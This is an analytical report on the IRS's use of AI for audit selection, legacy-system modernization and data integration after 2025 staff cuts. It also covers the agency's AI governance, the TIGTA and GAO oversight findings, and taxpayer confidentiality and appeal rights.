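Better audit selection could be worth the most for the largest partnerships. They can have hundreds of thousands of partners and many layers of ownership, and a partner may itself be a partnership. The IRS audited 2.7% of partnerships with at least $10 million in assets for tax year 2011 but less than 0.1% for 2023, while the number of such partnerships more than doubled, to 334,686.

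The Large Partnership Compliance model uses machine learning to look for outliers across a partnership's return and all its attached forms. Tax specialists tell its developers which transactions are risky, and employees called classifiers review the returns it flags. For tax year 2021, the IRS identified 1,617 potential large partnerships. It chose 82 returns for audit, including a few connected to the main cases. On average, these partnerships had more than $10 billion in assets.

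Of the 82 audits, the IRS had closed 36 by the end of December 2025, while 43 were still running and three had no examiner yet, according to Journal of Accountancy. Of the 36 closed audits, 33 (92%) ended with no change. The final rate will probably be lower, since no-change audits tend to finish first. But even if every remaining audit finds an error, the rate will be 40%, only slightly better than the 44% to 47% for partnership audits in general.

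TIGTA said that the IRS might need to refine the model. That is reasonable, but a no-change audit does not prove that the return was correct. The examiner may have run out of time or failed to follow a transaction through every layer of a partnership. The unit responsible for partnerships lost more than 20% of its 1,079 employees during 2025, and an overstretched team could get the same results with a good model as with a poor one. The IRS should have specialists re-examine some of the no-change cases before concluding that the model is at fault.

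The IRS also ran the model only once, so it excluded 2,204 qualifying returns that arrived after the cutoff date, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. The agency said it had lacked the staff and time to run the model again. Even with a model, people still have to prepare the data, check the output and decide what to do next.

### How much better selection would have to be

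If the IRS loses a fraction *d* of its examiners and the rest each do as many audits as before, the average amount of tax found per audit has to be 1 / (1 − *d*) times what it was to keep the total the same. With 26% fewer examiners, this is 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, so the average has to rise by about 35%.

Now suppose that the whole gain comes from avoiding no-change audits, and that audits which do find an error yield as much as before. If 60% of audits were productive at first, the share would have to rise to 60% × 1.35, or 81%. The actual loss of revenue agents was larger, which makes the target harder to reach:

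| Loss of examiners | Extra yield needed per audit | Productive share needed, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 35% | 81% |
| 33% | 49% | 90% |
| 40% | 67% | 100% |

In this example, perfect selection could make up for a loss of 40%, because 40% of the audits were already unproductive. To make up for a greater loss, the IRS would need larger adjustments or faster audits.

The 81% target is probably too low, because no-change audits are likely to take less time than productive ones. If a no-change audit takes 20 hours and a productive one takes 30, examiners who replace no-change audits with productive ones will have time for fewer audits overall. With 26% fewer examiners, about 91% of audits would then have to be productive.

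Finding larger errors is more promising, since the size of an adjustment has no 100% limit. The model piloted for individual returns suggests that this is possible, though with more audits of honest taxpayers.

AI could also speed up the audits themselves. Revenue agents can already use it to draft documents, and an AI agent like the one the IRS is piloting for fraud cases could organize a taxpayer's replies. If such tools let each examiner finish 10% more audits, the share of audits that must be productive in the original example would fall from 81% to about 74%, which looks much more achievable.

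The IRS is counting on faster work. It closed 103 individual audits per full-time employee in fiscal 2023 but 71 in fiscal 2025. Its target for fiscal 2026 was 95, a rise of 34%. Some of that increase could come from doing more mail audits, which would raise the count without making employees better at difficult cases.

### After the model has chosen

Identifying suspect returns achieves little without staff to pursue them, as an IRS campaign aimed at partnerships had shown before the staff cuts. In October 2023, the IRS wrote to 483 large partnerships whose balance sheets contained unexplained discrepancies. It received no reply from 163 and rejected the replies of another 182, leaving 345 returns with an unresolved problem. In April 2024, officials decided not to audit any of them on the basis of the letters, because they lacked staff and the usual three-year limit for examining the returns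 was approaching.

Using AI to choose which returns to audit helps only if the IRS has staff to audit them. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy an AI model for ranking returns because the program might no longer have that staff.

Once an audit starts, the examiner has to obtain records, question the taxpayer and work out what happened. Language models can help a great deal with reading and comparing documents, but they cannot make a partnership hand over its records. The IRS also still needs somebody to defend an adjustment if the taxpayer appeals, and a partnership with expensive advisers can contest each point. Choosing the right returns to audit does not shorten these disputes, and may lengthen them if more money is at stake.

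Alan Plumley's 2002 research, which TIGTA cites, found strong evidence that audits also encourage taxpayers who aren't audited to comply. Better selection could preserve some of this effect with fewer audits. If 100 out of 1,000 taxpayers are cheating, the IRS can catch 30 of them with either 50 audits that are 60% productive or 37 that are 81% productive, so a cheater's risk of being caught is the same in both cases.

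Taxpayers do not know how accurate the IRS's models are and are more likely to notice how often their friends, competitors and clients get audited. Advisers may also learn which entries attract attention and prepare returns to avoid them. Random audits make this harder, but an agency trying to raise the share of its audits that find additional tax owed has an incentive to cut them.

### What the missing audits may cost

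According to TIGTA, a 2024 study by Ryan Hess and colleagues, in which the IRS took part, reported that audits of complex partnerships bring in an average of $20 for every dollar spent. The average adjustment was eight times as large as in audits of large corporations. Because the $20 figure is an average, spending one more dollar would not necessarily raise another $20, and the early results from the 82 partnerships are a reason not to assume it would.

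A broader calculation also suggests that enforcement brings in more than it costs. In fiscal 2025, the IRS spent $7.2 billion on enforcement and collected $93.8 billion from it, about $13 for each dollar spent. Much of this came from notices that needed little labor, and some people would have paid anyway. But the government would have gained money from the staff departures only if the employees who left had been less than a tenth as productive as the average.

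That supports former Treasury adviser Natasha Sarin's argument that cutting IRS staff loses more money than it saves. Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026) reports the same conclusion about the fall in audits. The figures for fiscal 2025 are inconclusive. Audit revenue fell by $3.5 billion from the year before, more than the $2.1 billion drop in enforcement spending that the IRS expected for fiscal 2026. But audit revenue was unusually high in fiscal 2024, and the fiscal 2025 total was only $0.6 billion lower than in fiscal 2023.

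TIGTA made a more specific forecast in October 2025. Hill estimated that nearly $360 million in fraudulent refunds might get through in the 2026 filing season because the unit that stops them had lost 18% of its staff. TIGTA does not appear to have published a later count showing whether this happened.

Total tax receipts have so far been consistent with Bessent's optimism. Taxpayers paid a record $5.3 trillion in fiscal 2025, up 4.2% from the year before. Enforcement accounts for less than 2% of that sum, so a strong economy or inflation can easily hide the revenue lost from fewer audits. TIGTA expects the effects of the cuts "to become more apparent over time", Journal of Accountancy reported. An audit of a large corporation takes about 36 months on average, and audits of large partnerships can also take years. Much of the money from audits that the IRS did not open in 2025 would have arrived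 in 2027 or 2028.

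## Does the IRS have the people, data and computer systems that the plan needs?

The IRS does not yet have the people, data or computer systems that the plan needs. It has lost many of the people who built and oversaw its AI, and in late 2025 most of its data repositories were still outside its common data platform. Its core record of individual taxpayers' accounts still updates overnight. AI can now translate old computer code very quickly, which should help, but someone has to check that the new software calculates people's taxes correctly, and the agency has been losing the people who can do that.

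### The AI specialists who left

Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full time or part time, GAO found. They made up about 10% of the unit, and most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. Some were AI experts whom the IRS had dismissed as probationary employees. The IRS later rehired a few, but others had found jobs elsewhere. The unit also moved many of its remaining AI staff to other work.

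A smaller team under the chief technology officer was supporting 11 AI projects in January 2025. By May it had lost half its staff and two contracts that supplied extra people, and had paused its work on 10 of the 11 projects. The IT department's chief of AI went on administrative leave in March, and three directors in the research unit resigned.

The purchasing office matters almost as much, because about 80% of the IRS's AI use cases involve a contract. That office lost over 40% of its staff between May and June 2025. The Treasury also began requiring secretary-level approval for new contracts. For one platform that supports a data warehouse and several AI tools, the IRS could renew its licenses for only six months at a time, and officials had to justify each renewal.

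GAO found that the IRS had neither identified the skills it needed for AI nor made a plan to fill the gaps. The official in charge of workforce planning said the Treasury and the IRS had to finish their strategic plans first. The IRS's short-term hiring plans focused on customer support and auditors. The plans also included some computer engineers, computer scientists and a data scientist, but no positions specifically for AI. The IRS had special authority to hire data scientists quickly but could not use it during the hiring freeze, so managers relied on training existing staff instead. GAO expected training to close only some of the gaps. The IRS agreed to identify the skills and write a plan.

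These findings mostly describe 2025, and the IRS has since resumed hiring. In April 2026 an employee said IT leaders planned to hire 175 people, according to GovExec's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech*. That would replace about 7% of the IT employees who had left by January.

A skills plan would have been most useful before the cuts, but the IRS had put its strategic workforce plan on hold. GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) concludes that the staff reductions "were not targeted or strategic." The agency refused nobody the first deferred resignation offer and refused only nine filing season employees the second. Employees therefore largely decided which skills the IRS would lose, and those with good job prospects elsewhere probably found it easiest to leave.

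### How much of the IT department is left

Published figures for the loss of IT staff range from 16% to 42%:

| Reported loss | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Net fall in headcount, from 8,504 to 7,135 | October 2024 to October 2025 |
| 29% | 2,497 departures | January 2025 to January 2026 |
| 31% | More than 2,600 departures | January to mid-December 2025 |
| 42% | 2,497 departures plus 1,143 transfers | January 2025 to January 2026 |

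The 16% comes from *The Internal Revenue Service's Readiness for the 2026 Filing Season* (2026), a January memo by Diana Tengesdal, TIGTA's head of audit. Tengesdal counted everyone in the IT department, though FedScoop described the figure as the decline in one job classification. The figure is low partly because new hires offset some departures, and partly because the count stops on 4 October 2025, before the last deferred resignations took effect. The whole agency's headcount fell from 81,456 on that date to about 74,000 in January.

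The 31% is the National Taxpayer Advocate's count, which GovExec reported. The 29% and the 42% both come from TIGTA and differ because of a reorganization. Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Shifts 1,000 IT Employees to Chief Operating Division* (2025) reported that the IRS told about 1,000 IT employees in December 2025 that they would move to the chief operating officer's division. TIGTA later put the number at 1,143.

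The transferred employees still worked for the IRS, so 29% is the better measure of how many people left. The 42% is closer to the share of staff whom the chief information officer could no longer assign to projects. TIGTA's figures imply that about 5,000 of roughly 8,600 employees remained in the department, not counting new hires. The IRS later sent some of the transferred employees to help with the filing season.

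Before the reorganization, more than 1,300 IRS IT employees took a skills assessment. The IRS told them it would show their collective strengths and where they needed to develop, but officials later told TIGTA that they had not used the results for any decision. That looks like a wasted opportunity, because the agency did not know which skills it was short of.

The department has coped better than some officials feared. Tengesdal warned that the IRS might be unable to update its processing systems for the 2026 season, and an internal report in December 2025 predicted that critical technology would not be ready in time. FedScoop's *IRS inventories rose in 2026 following staff cuts, programming delay* reports that the programming for paper returns was late. But the main electronic systems worked, even in a year of major tax changes. The remaining staff can evidently keep most of the old systems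 running, though replacing those systems at the same time is a much bigger job.

### A master file that updates overnight

The Individual Master File is the IRS's core system for individual taxpayers' accounts. It dates from the 1960s, and although it runs on modern hardware, its code is in assembly language and COBOL, an early language for business software. Each line of assembly language corresponds roughly to one instruction for a particular kind of processor, so a simple calculation can take many lines, and the code's purpose is rarely obvious. The Tax Policy Center notes that programmers who know either language are now hard to find and that the old code slows the IRS's response to changes in tax law.

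The master file works in batches. Returns, payments and employees' corrections accumulate during the day. At night, programs check them, post them to taxpayers' accounts and work out what should follow, such as a refund or a notice. The programs then send the results to other systems, including those that screen returns for fraud, track audits and compare returns with employers' reports. Nobody uses the master file directly. According to a privacy assessment that the IRS (2026) approved in May, employees look up accounts by typing command codes into another system, and the master file uses neither AI nor cloud computing.

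This limits what AI can do for a taxpayer. Suppose someone pays a $2,000 tax bill on Tuesday morning and calls that afternoon. An AI assistant that relies on the master file will still report a $2,000 debt, because the payment has not posted. A better language model would not correct the balance. The IRS can solve this by letting the assistant check pending payments too, but that requires connecting the assistant to whichever system holds them.

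The IRS has tried to replace the master file since 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), a GAO official told Congress in 2004 that the first attempt, the Customer Account Data Engine, was the "linchpin" of modernization because most IRS systems depended on the file's data. That attempt failed, and the IRS started again with a second version. Nextgov's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) reports that John Koskinen, a former commissioner, compared the work to fixing a plane in flight.

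By May 2024 the IRS had converted core code into Java, a widely used modern language, and was testing the new system. It then postponed the switch until after the 2025 filing season, a delay that would cost up to $70 million, according to GovExec's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The new processing engine went into production in 2025, though more work remains. Replacing assembly code with Java makes the system easier to maintain but does not by itself make the data more current, and the privacy assessment of May 2026 still describes nightly runs.

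### Joining up the data

Much of the data an AI tool needs is outside the master file. FedScoop reported that TIGTA has called the agency's data repositories "complex, voluminous, and fragmented." If an AI agent working on a fraud case cannot access a record it needs, an employee has to find it, and the agent saves much less time.

The IRS is relying mainly on the Enterprise Data Platform, a cloud system it launched in April 2022, to give employees and software a common source of data. The platform cost about $178.4 million from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026). TIGTA found that the IRS had connected 41 of its 187 data repositories, or 22%, to the platform by October 2025.

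The platform looks further along when measured against the IRS's own plan. By December 2025 the team had loaded 37 of the 59 datasets on its list (63%), plus nine others. It expected to load the remaining 22 by the end of September 2026, but the IRS does not appear to have announced whether it did. If one dataset roughly equals one repository, the full list and the nine other datasets would together cover only about 36% of the 187 repositories.

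But the repositories differ greatly in size and usefulness, and the platform already holds records on more than 360 million individual taxpayers and 160 million businesses. The frequent changes to the plan are more worrying than the 22% figure, because developers can't easily build an AI tool around data that the IRS may drop from the schedule. The IRS revised the plan six times in three years and dropped 21 approved datasets, either because a division had not completed the necessary steps or because its priorities had changed.

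The IRS plans deeper changes to some older systems. It plans to replace the assembly and COBOL programs that handle its file of information returns, the forms that employers and banks send in, with cloud software. The new software would draw on the platform and work in near real time, which would reduce delays.

The IRS has also hired Palantir, a data analysis company, to make its data easier for other software to use. A contract from September 2025, worth up to $14.2 million over one year, covers a "unified" application programming interface (API), according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. An API is a standard way for one program to request data from another. The contract also describes a "semantic layer", which gives data from different systems common names and meanings. For example, one system's "balance" might include interest that another leaves out, so a program that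 combined the two would get the wrong total.

According to 404 Media's *Here is the Contract for Palantir's Super API for the IRS*, contract documents the outlet obtained describe the goal as making IRS data "easily accessible to any app" through Palantir's Foundry software. The documents don't show how much Palantir has connected. An API can't make the underlying data more current, so a request for a balance that updates overnight will return last night's balance. People who know the old systems also have to tell Palantir's engineers what each field means.

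Palantir's work for the agency's criminal investigators is older and much larger. Since 2018 the investigators have used its software to find links between tax returns, bank records and other data, and the IRS has paid the company more than $130 million for it, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026). Even so, the documents that 404 Media obtained describe investigators who had no central place to store their cases and kept files in folders on their own computers and in locked cabinets.

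### The money

The IRS does not have a precise figure for its AI spending. According to GAO, the IRS estimated that its IT department and research unit together spent over $58 million on AI in fiscal 2024. The research unit estimated its own AI spending at over $28 million for fiscal 2025 and $32 million for fiscal 2026. These later figures leave out the IT department, so they do not show a cut. None of the estimates includes all staff costs, which could add more than 30%, or the cost of maintaining AI tools.

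These sums are small next to the operations support account, which pays for most of the agency's technology. Congress gave the account $4.1 billion in fiscal 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Sends Funding Bill With IRS Cuts to Trump’s Desk* puts the fiscal 2026 amount at $3.2 billion. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Partial Government Shutdown Ends With Funding Deal That Will Slash IRS Budget* (2026) puts the cut at $941 million, or 23%. The account also pays for rent, postage and security, so the cut to IT spending alone may differ. The research unit's $32 million is about 1% of the fiscal 2026 amount, so the IRS could protect its AI projects and still underfund the systems that supply their data.

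In early February 2026, Congress approved $11.2 billion in annual funding for the IRS for fiscal 2026, 9% less than the $12.3 billion of fiscal 2025. The White House had wanted a 20% cut, and the Treasury Department had requested $9.8 billion. Some sources cite the proposed 20% rather than the actual 9%, including GAO's review of AI, which came out in March, after Congress had approved the smaller cut. *House Spending Panel Proposes $1B IRS Funding Cut* (Glover, 2026) reported a House committee's plan to cut another $1 billion for fiscal 2027.

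To save money, the IRS had also canceled 344 contracts by July 2025, but TIGTA found that the savings were limited or unknown because the agency had already spent most of the money or had not committed any. The $2 billion in IT savings that Bisignano claims may come mainly from other contracts or later renegotiations. The agency also spent $61 million on an in-house system for digitizing paper before its leaders stopped the work in spring 2025 and turned to contractors.

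In June 2026 a panel of outside advisers, the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee, called uncertain funding the IRS's most pressing obstacle and urged Congress to provide "flexible, sustainable, predictable, multi-year funding", according to Journal of Accountancy's *Advisory panel urges sustained IRS funding, expanded AI, tax simplification*. The committee strongly supports more AI, including better identity-theft filters, but considers modern core systems and stronger in-house expertise essential to expanding it safely. It shares much of Bisignano's agenda but disagrees that the agency can carry it out on shrinking annual budgets.

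### A plan that GAO has not seen

The Treasury paused the IRS's modernization program in March 2025, after the agency had spent about $5.7 billion of its Inflation Reduction Act money on technology. That month the IRS also disbanded the office that coordinated the program. It began a new planning effort in April and soon aimed to substantially complete most key projects within two years, according to Thomson Reuters.

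A year later, David Hinchman, GAO's director for IT and cybersecurity, said that the IRS had published "very little" about its new approach, GovExec reported. He still could not tell how it related to the old strategy or which projects would continue. One IRS IT employee said that staff used to have access to detailed plans but now had only abstract ones.

Without a published plan, Congress cannot judge whether the IRS is on schedule or whether a given system will be ready before the employees it is meant to replace have left. An unpublished plan may still be good, and the old plan's length did not guarantee results. GAO also recommended a dedicated team to manage the agency's reforms from day to day. The IRS neither agreed nor disagreed.

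### Can AI rebuild the systems itself?

Bisignano's supporters can reasonably respond that if AI can write software, the IRS may not need thousands of programmers or a decade of funding to modernize. IRS leaders said in 2025 that they wanted to rely more on generative AI to convert old code.

Recent results outside government make the idea credible. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how the AI model Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days. Bun is a tool that developers use to run JavaScript programs.

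The central part of the master file was smaller, at about 200,000 lines of assembly language, according to Federal News Network. At Sumner's pace, an AI could translate that much code in about four days. Assembly language is harder to interpret than Bun's original code, but even at a tenth of that pace, the job would take about six weeks.

The IRS had a Java version of core code by May 2024 but did not put the new engine into production until 2025. Translating the code faster would not have shortened that wait, though it could save a lot of time on systems that the IRS has yet to convert, such as the master file for businesses.

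Part of the testing should carry over well, because the IRS can run the same night's transactions through the old and new versions of the program and investigate every difference. This method suits a batch system, which takes in one set of files and produces another. AI can also write more tests and explain poorly documented code, which would partly make up for the loss of experienced programmers.

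But matching the old program shows only that the new one behaves the same way, including any mistakes. When Congress changes the law, as it did with the new deduction for tips, there are no old answers to match. Someone who understands the statute has to work out the correct tax for a range of sample returns before any test can show whether the code is right. AI can draft those answers too, but the IRS remains responsible for them and needs people who can spot errors.

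Documentation is another weakness. In its privacy assessment for the master file, the IRS reported having no data dictionary on file, meaning a list of what each field contains. An AI can infer many of the meanings from the code, but it may not be able to tell whether a strange exception is a bug or a deliberate fix for a decades-old problem unless someone wrote down the reason or still remembers it.

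The IRS also has less room for error than most software developers. Hundreds of its systems depend on the master file. It received 140.2 million individual returns in the 2026 season, so a fault that affected one return in 10,000 would cause errors in about 14,000 taxpayers' accounts. Even if the IRS withdrew a faulty release, it could not easily recall the refunds and notices it had already sent.

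In August 2025 Danny Werfel, the former commissioner, said that AI could greatly speed up the work on old code if the IRS used it well. He also warned that new technology needs testing, and that the agency had lost many of the people who "know where the potholes are." In *Former IRS Commissioner*, Werfel (2026) praised his successors for using AI to maintain old code, which he considered less risky than replacing it. His account fits poorly with the conversion plan that GovExec described, though the IRS may be maintaining some systems and converting others. Using AI for maintenance would reduce the need for scarce programmers, but it would leave the overnight delay in place.

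An IT employee complained to GovExec in April 2026 that managers were "shoving AI at us" without the right tools. AI coding tools are improving so fast that this complaint may soon be out of date, but the shortage of people who know the tax systems will take longer to fix.

Douglas O'Donnell, who worked at the IRS for almost four decades and was twice acting commissioner, thinks the cuts came at the wrong stage. In *‘It’s hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was’* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says that the agency had underinvested in technology under several administrations, and that having fewer workers at first set back its long effort to automate. He expects the damage to show over years. The IRS again pointed to the 2026 filing season and said it expected to end the year with about as many staff as it had at the start.

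Paper returns illustrate his point about timing. They make up 6% of returns but account for 72% of processing costs. The IRS hopes to cut its spending on paper processing from $450 million to less than $20 million by 2029. Savings that large would justify a smaller staff once the new system worked. Until then, the agency has to pay people to run the old process while others build and test its replacement.

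## Who checks the IRS's AI, and what protects taxpayers?

The IRS's own managers do most of the checking. They work under safeguards that the White House set in 2025, which the agency had not fully applied by September 2026. Tax law gives people stronger protection. Someone who disputes a bill for extra tax after an audit can usually challenge it in an independent court before paying. But taxpayers are unlikely to learn that a model picked their return for audit, and they have no general right to appeal the selection.

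### The rules, from the White House down

On 3 April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent federal agencies memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum. It reserves its main safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy, safety or access to critical government services.

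The Treasury published a plan for complying with the memorandum in December 2025. The IRS (2026) issued an AI governance policy on 10 February as part of the Internal Revenue Manual, its rulebook for staff. The policy combines OMB's requirements with the Treasury's and lists 16 kinds of use that officials must presume to be high-impact. One is AI that "informs or influences" whether the IRS audits a taxpayer, or which parts of a return it audits. The list also includes detecting fraud against government services and screening job applicants, so officials should presume that several IRS tools besides the audit models are high-impact.

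The policy does not count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people, no matter how much it decides. FixERS, the program that corrects errors on tax returns, seems to fit this description, so it probably needs none of the safeguards, even though it settles many cases without an employee. The exclusion makes some sense because anyone can read a fixed rule and see what it will do, but a mistaken rule can still affect every return it is applied to.

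### How an audit model should get approved

Suppose that the division that audits small businesses wants a model to score sole proprietors' returns by how much income they have probably left out. Under the February policy, the project would go through roughly these steps:

1. An "accountable official", usually an executive in the division, approves the purpose and the money. The project team enters the model in the IRS's AI inventory.
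2. The official decides whether the model is high-impact. Because it would influence who gets audited, the official has to presume that it is or justify a different answer in writing.
3. The team tests the model before using it. It might score old returns whose audits have finished, and compare the scores with the extra tax that examiners found.
4. The team writes an impact assessment covering the model's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects, its cost and the schedule for reassessing it. The division also assesses the effects on privacy and civil liberties, because the model uses personal data.
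5. The AI Assurance Team, a group of lawyers, privacy specialists, technologists and researchers from across the IRS, checks that the safeguards are in place. The official then accepts the remaining risk, and the inventory records the official's name and the date.
6. The IRS trains the employees who will use the scores, and makes sure that people can intervene when a score looks wrong.
7. The team monitors the model's performance and any harm it causes. If the model performs badly, the official has to take it out of use until the team has fixed it.
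8. The IRS offers taxpayers a consistent way to seek a remedy or appeal, and the team takes account of feedback from users and the public.

Steps 3, 4 and 6 to 8 contain the seven safeguards in M-25-21. The policy gives most of them only a line each and refers teams to OMB's requirements for details, so their effect depends heavily on how seriously each team takes them.

### How a model can skip a safeguard

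The official could decide that the model is not high-impact. AI that merely influences an audit decision is presumed to be high-impact, but the final determination depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for the decision. The official could argue that the score only suggests returns and that an employee makes the choice. The assurance team would review this argument, and the IRS's data and analytics board would make the final decision. The rule gives divisions an awkward incentive to insist that a human decides, because doing so strengthens their case for going without the safeguards, including the one meant to ensure that the human's review is real.

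The same board can exempt a pilot from one or more of the safeguards. A pilot can involve real taxpayers, since the policy treats pilots that affect the agency's work as operational use.

Once a model is in full use, only the Treasury's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard. The IRS has to show that the safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical operations, and the Treasury must recertify each waiver every year. Keeping this power outside the IRS is sensible, but the separation is weaker while Scott Bessent is both Treasury Secretary and the legal head of the IRS.

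The internal reviewers also work closely with the people they review. The IRS's responsible AI official is its chief data and analytics officer, who helps chair the board. That officer's research unit often helps other divisions build their AI. This means the reviewers understand the models, but the unit has an interest in getting its own projects approved.

Outside checks come later, from TIGTA and GAO. TIGTA is part of the Treasury but operates independently, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), and GAO works for Congress. They can embarrass the IRS but can't order it to stop using a model.

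### TIGTA's audit of September 2026

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which TIGTA issued on 24 September 2026, examined how well the IRS was following these rules, according to Targeted News Service. Cohn reported that in some cases the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of its AI.

The auditors also looked at how the agency checks the data behind its high-impact models. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that one of five cases had documents describing how the IRS had tested it, and the other four had none. Managers in the research unit told TIGTA that their staff had done the checks. The managers accepted that better records would probably lead to better decisions about risk, but they had not made written procedures a priority.

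Five cases are too few for a precise estimate. If TIGTA had picked them at random from a large group in which half the models had proper records, it would still have found proper records for one or none of the five about 19% of the time. A model without proper records may still be sound, but the assurance team can't confirm a check that wasn't recorded, and a new employee can't repeat it. This is a serious weakness because the IRS has lost many of the people who ran the original checks.

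TIGTA recommended standard procedures for judging data quality and written records of whether the data suits its purpose. The IRS agreed and said it had already made these changes. TIGTA also recommended that the IRS follow OMB's requirements for high-impact AI. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI in use "as of November 2026", which could be a deadline or the date that determines which models must be assessed. The agency does not appear to have announced that the assessments are finished.

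Agencies had a year from M-25-21's publication, until April 2026, to put the safeguards in place. Some high-impact models were therefore in use for months after the deadline without the assessment that should have preceded their use.

The IRS's 2024 policy sent AI projects through a central review. That November, in *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), TIGTA urged the agency to set up its new oversight structure faster. Instead, the IRS suspended the central reviews in March 2025 as federal guidance changed. GAO found that the team overseeing AI governance had lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A year after making its recommendation, TIGTA still listed it as open. The February 2026 policy restored central review only for certain aspects of high-impact AI.

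### AI that the overseers did not know about

The safeguards can work only if the governance team knows which AI the agency uses. In the June 2025 inventory, GAO found at least one quality problem in 62 entries, a number equal to about half of the 126 active use cases. Many entries stated no benefit, and nearly 10% lacked basic facts such as whether the AI was already in operation. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. That is a fair choice for a short-staffed team, but nobody can weigh a model's risks against its benefits if the entry doesn't list the benefits.

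One entry covered a model that the IRS had built to select returns for research audits. Two other divisions had since begun using it to choose returns that looked risky. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because the goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because each division deals with different taxpayers and may create different risks. GAO has the better argument, because a model that works well for one group can perform badly for another, and a single entry makes it easy to skip assessing the model for the other group.

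The inventory also omitted several AI tools that the Criminal Investigation unit had obtained from contractors to gather online information for criminal cases. The unit's officials found OMB's 2024 instructions on commercial tools unclear and worried about revealing information to people outside law enforcement. They planned to add seven entries to the inventory. Under the new policy, a unit can keep especially sensitive entries in a separate database, as long as it declares how many there are and opens the database to authorized oversight.

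In another case, IRS officials did not know they were using AI. ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities for the IRS, used AI in its service, including biometric technology. The agency began adding it to the inventory after GAO raised the omission in June 2025. A procurement official told GAO that the IRS still had thousands of contract documents to check for other AI.

GAO found that nobody was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. Five divisions had at least six tools for extracting data from paper forms, and two divisions had separate models for finding audit issues on the same tax form. Officials in the division with the newer model said they might not have built it had they known about the other. Governance officials told GAO that they had always put innovation and speed first. Duplicate models also add work for a depleted oversight staff, which has to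 review each one.

The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations. GAO listed them all as open in spring 2026 and expected an update from the IRS in the fall, but none appears to have been published. The February policy settled part of the recommendation on contracted and law enforcement AI, so GAO narrowed it to the IRS's internal communications.

### Keeping tax data confidential

Section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns confidential, along with most of what the IRS knows about a taxpayer, including whether it is auditing them. Employees may disclose this information only where the code allows, for example to state tax agencies. Contractors can receive it for tax administration and are bound by similar restrictions. A willful unauthorized disclosure is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and the taxpayer can sue for damages.

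These rules apply whether the information is on paper or in a language model. The IRS policy also bars employees from putting taxpayer data into public chatbots and requires AI systems to record all access to that data.

The agency's computer security is weaker than these rules suggest. A report covered in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report* (O'Bannon, 2026) found that the program was not effective that year. Six of seven sampled systems had critical flaws that the IRS had not fixed within the required 30 days.

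A late repair doesn't mean a breach occurred, and the IRS has hundreds of other systems. But the AI plan depends on combining data and making it easier for software to access. An intruder who got into the Enterprise Data Platform or Palantir's interface could see far more than one who broke into a single old database.

The staff cuts created a smaller risk from missing equipment. About 22,000 employees who left between April and July 2025 had more than 32,000 pieces of IT equipment, and 594 were still missing in April 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. TIGTA warned that the missing laptops and phones might contain taxpayer data because nobody had wiped them. The IRS gave TIGTA evidence that the former employees had not used its network after leaving.

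### Notice, appeal and the courts

When an IRS audit ends in a proposal for more tax, the taxpayer normally has several chances to object. They can ask the Independent Office of Appeals, which is part of the IRS but separate from its auditors, to reconsider. If they still disagree, the IRS has to send a notice of deficiency before it can charge the extra tax. The taxpayer then generally has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court, and the IRS usually can't collect the disputed amount while the case is pending. The taxpayer can instead pay first and sue for a refund in another federal court.

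These rights protect taxpayers well against a wrong bill, but much less against being audited for a poor reason. Since *Greenberg's Express v. Commissioner* (1974), the Tax Court has generally refused to examine how the IRS arrived at a notice of deficiency. The court decides for itself how much tax is due. A taxpayer who owes nothing should therefore win, however bad the model was, but will already have spent months finding records and perhaps paying an accountant.

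The IRS can act faster on arithmetic or clerical errors by charging the extra tax immediately. A taxpayer who does not object within 60 days loses the chance to contest the change in Tax Court before paying. A computer can produce these notices in seconds, but a taxpayer's reply may end up in the IRS's large backlog of letters, so poor service can weaken taxpayers' legal rights.

Taxpayers also bear much of the risk of bad advice. They generally still owe the correct tax if a chatbot's answer leads them to file a wrong return. Cohn (2026) pointed out this danger in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*.

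### What a taxpayer can find out

The Treasury's AI inventory and the companion to GAO's report are both public. They show what kinds of AI the IRS has, except for the uses it withholds, but not whether a model flagged a particular person's return.

The IRS usually has no duty to tell that person either. The Biden-era memorandum that M-25-21 replaced required agencies, with some exceptions, to notify people when the use of high-risk AI led to an adverse decision about them. The seven current safeguards don't include notification. IRS policy tells employees who use AI to generate text to disclose it "as appropriate".

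Asking for the file may not help, because Section 6103 lets the Treasury keep its standards for selecting returns secret if releasing them would seriously impair tax enforcement. The IRS has long withheld audit scores on this basis. Publishing them would help tax advisers game the scores, which is a good reason for secrecy but a less convincing one once the IRS has frozen someone's refund. An honest taxpayer then needs to know what looked wrong to correct it, and the IRS could explain that without publishing the model.

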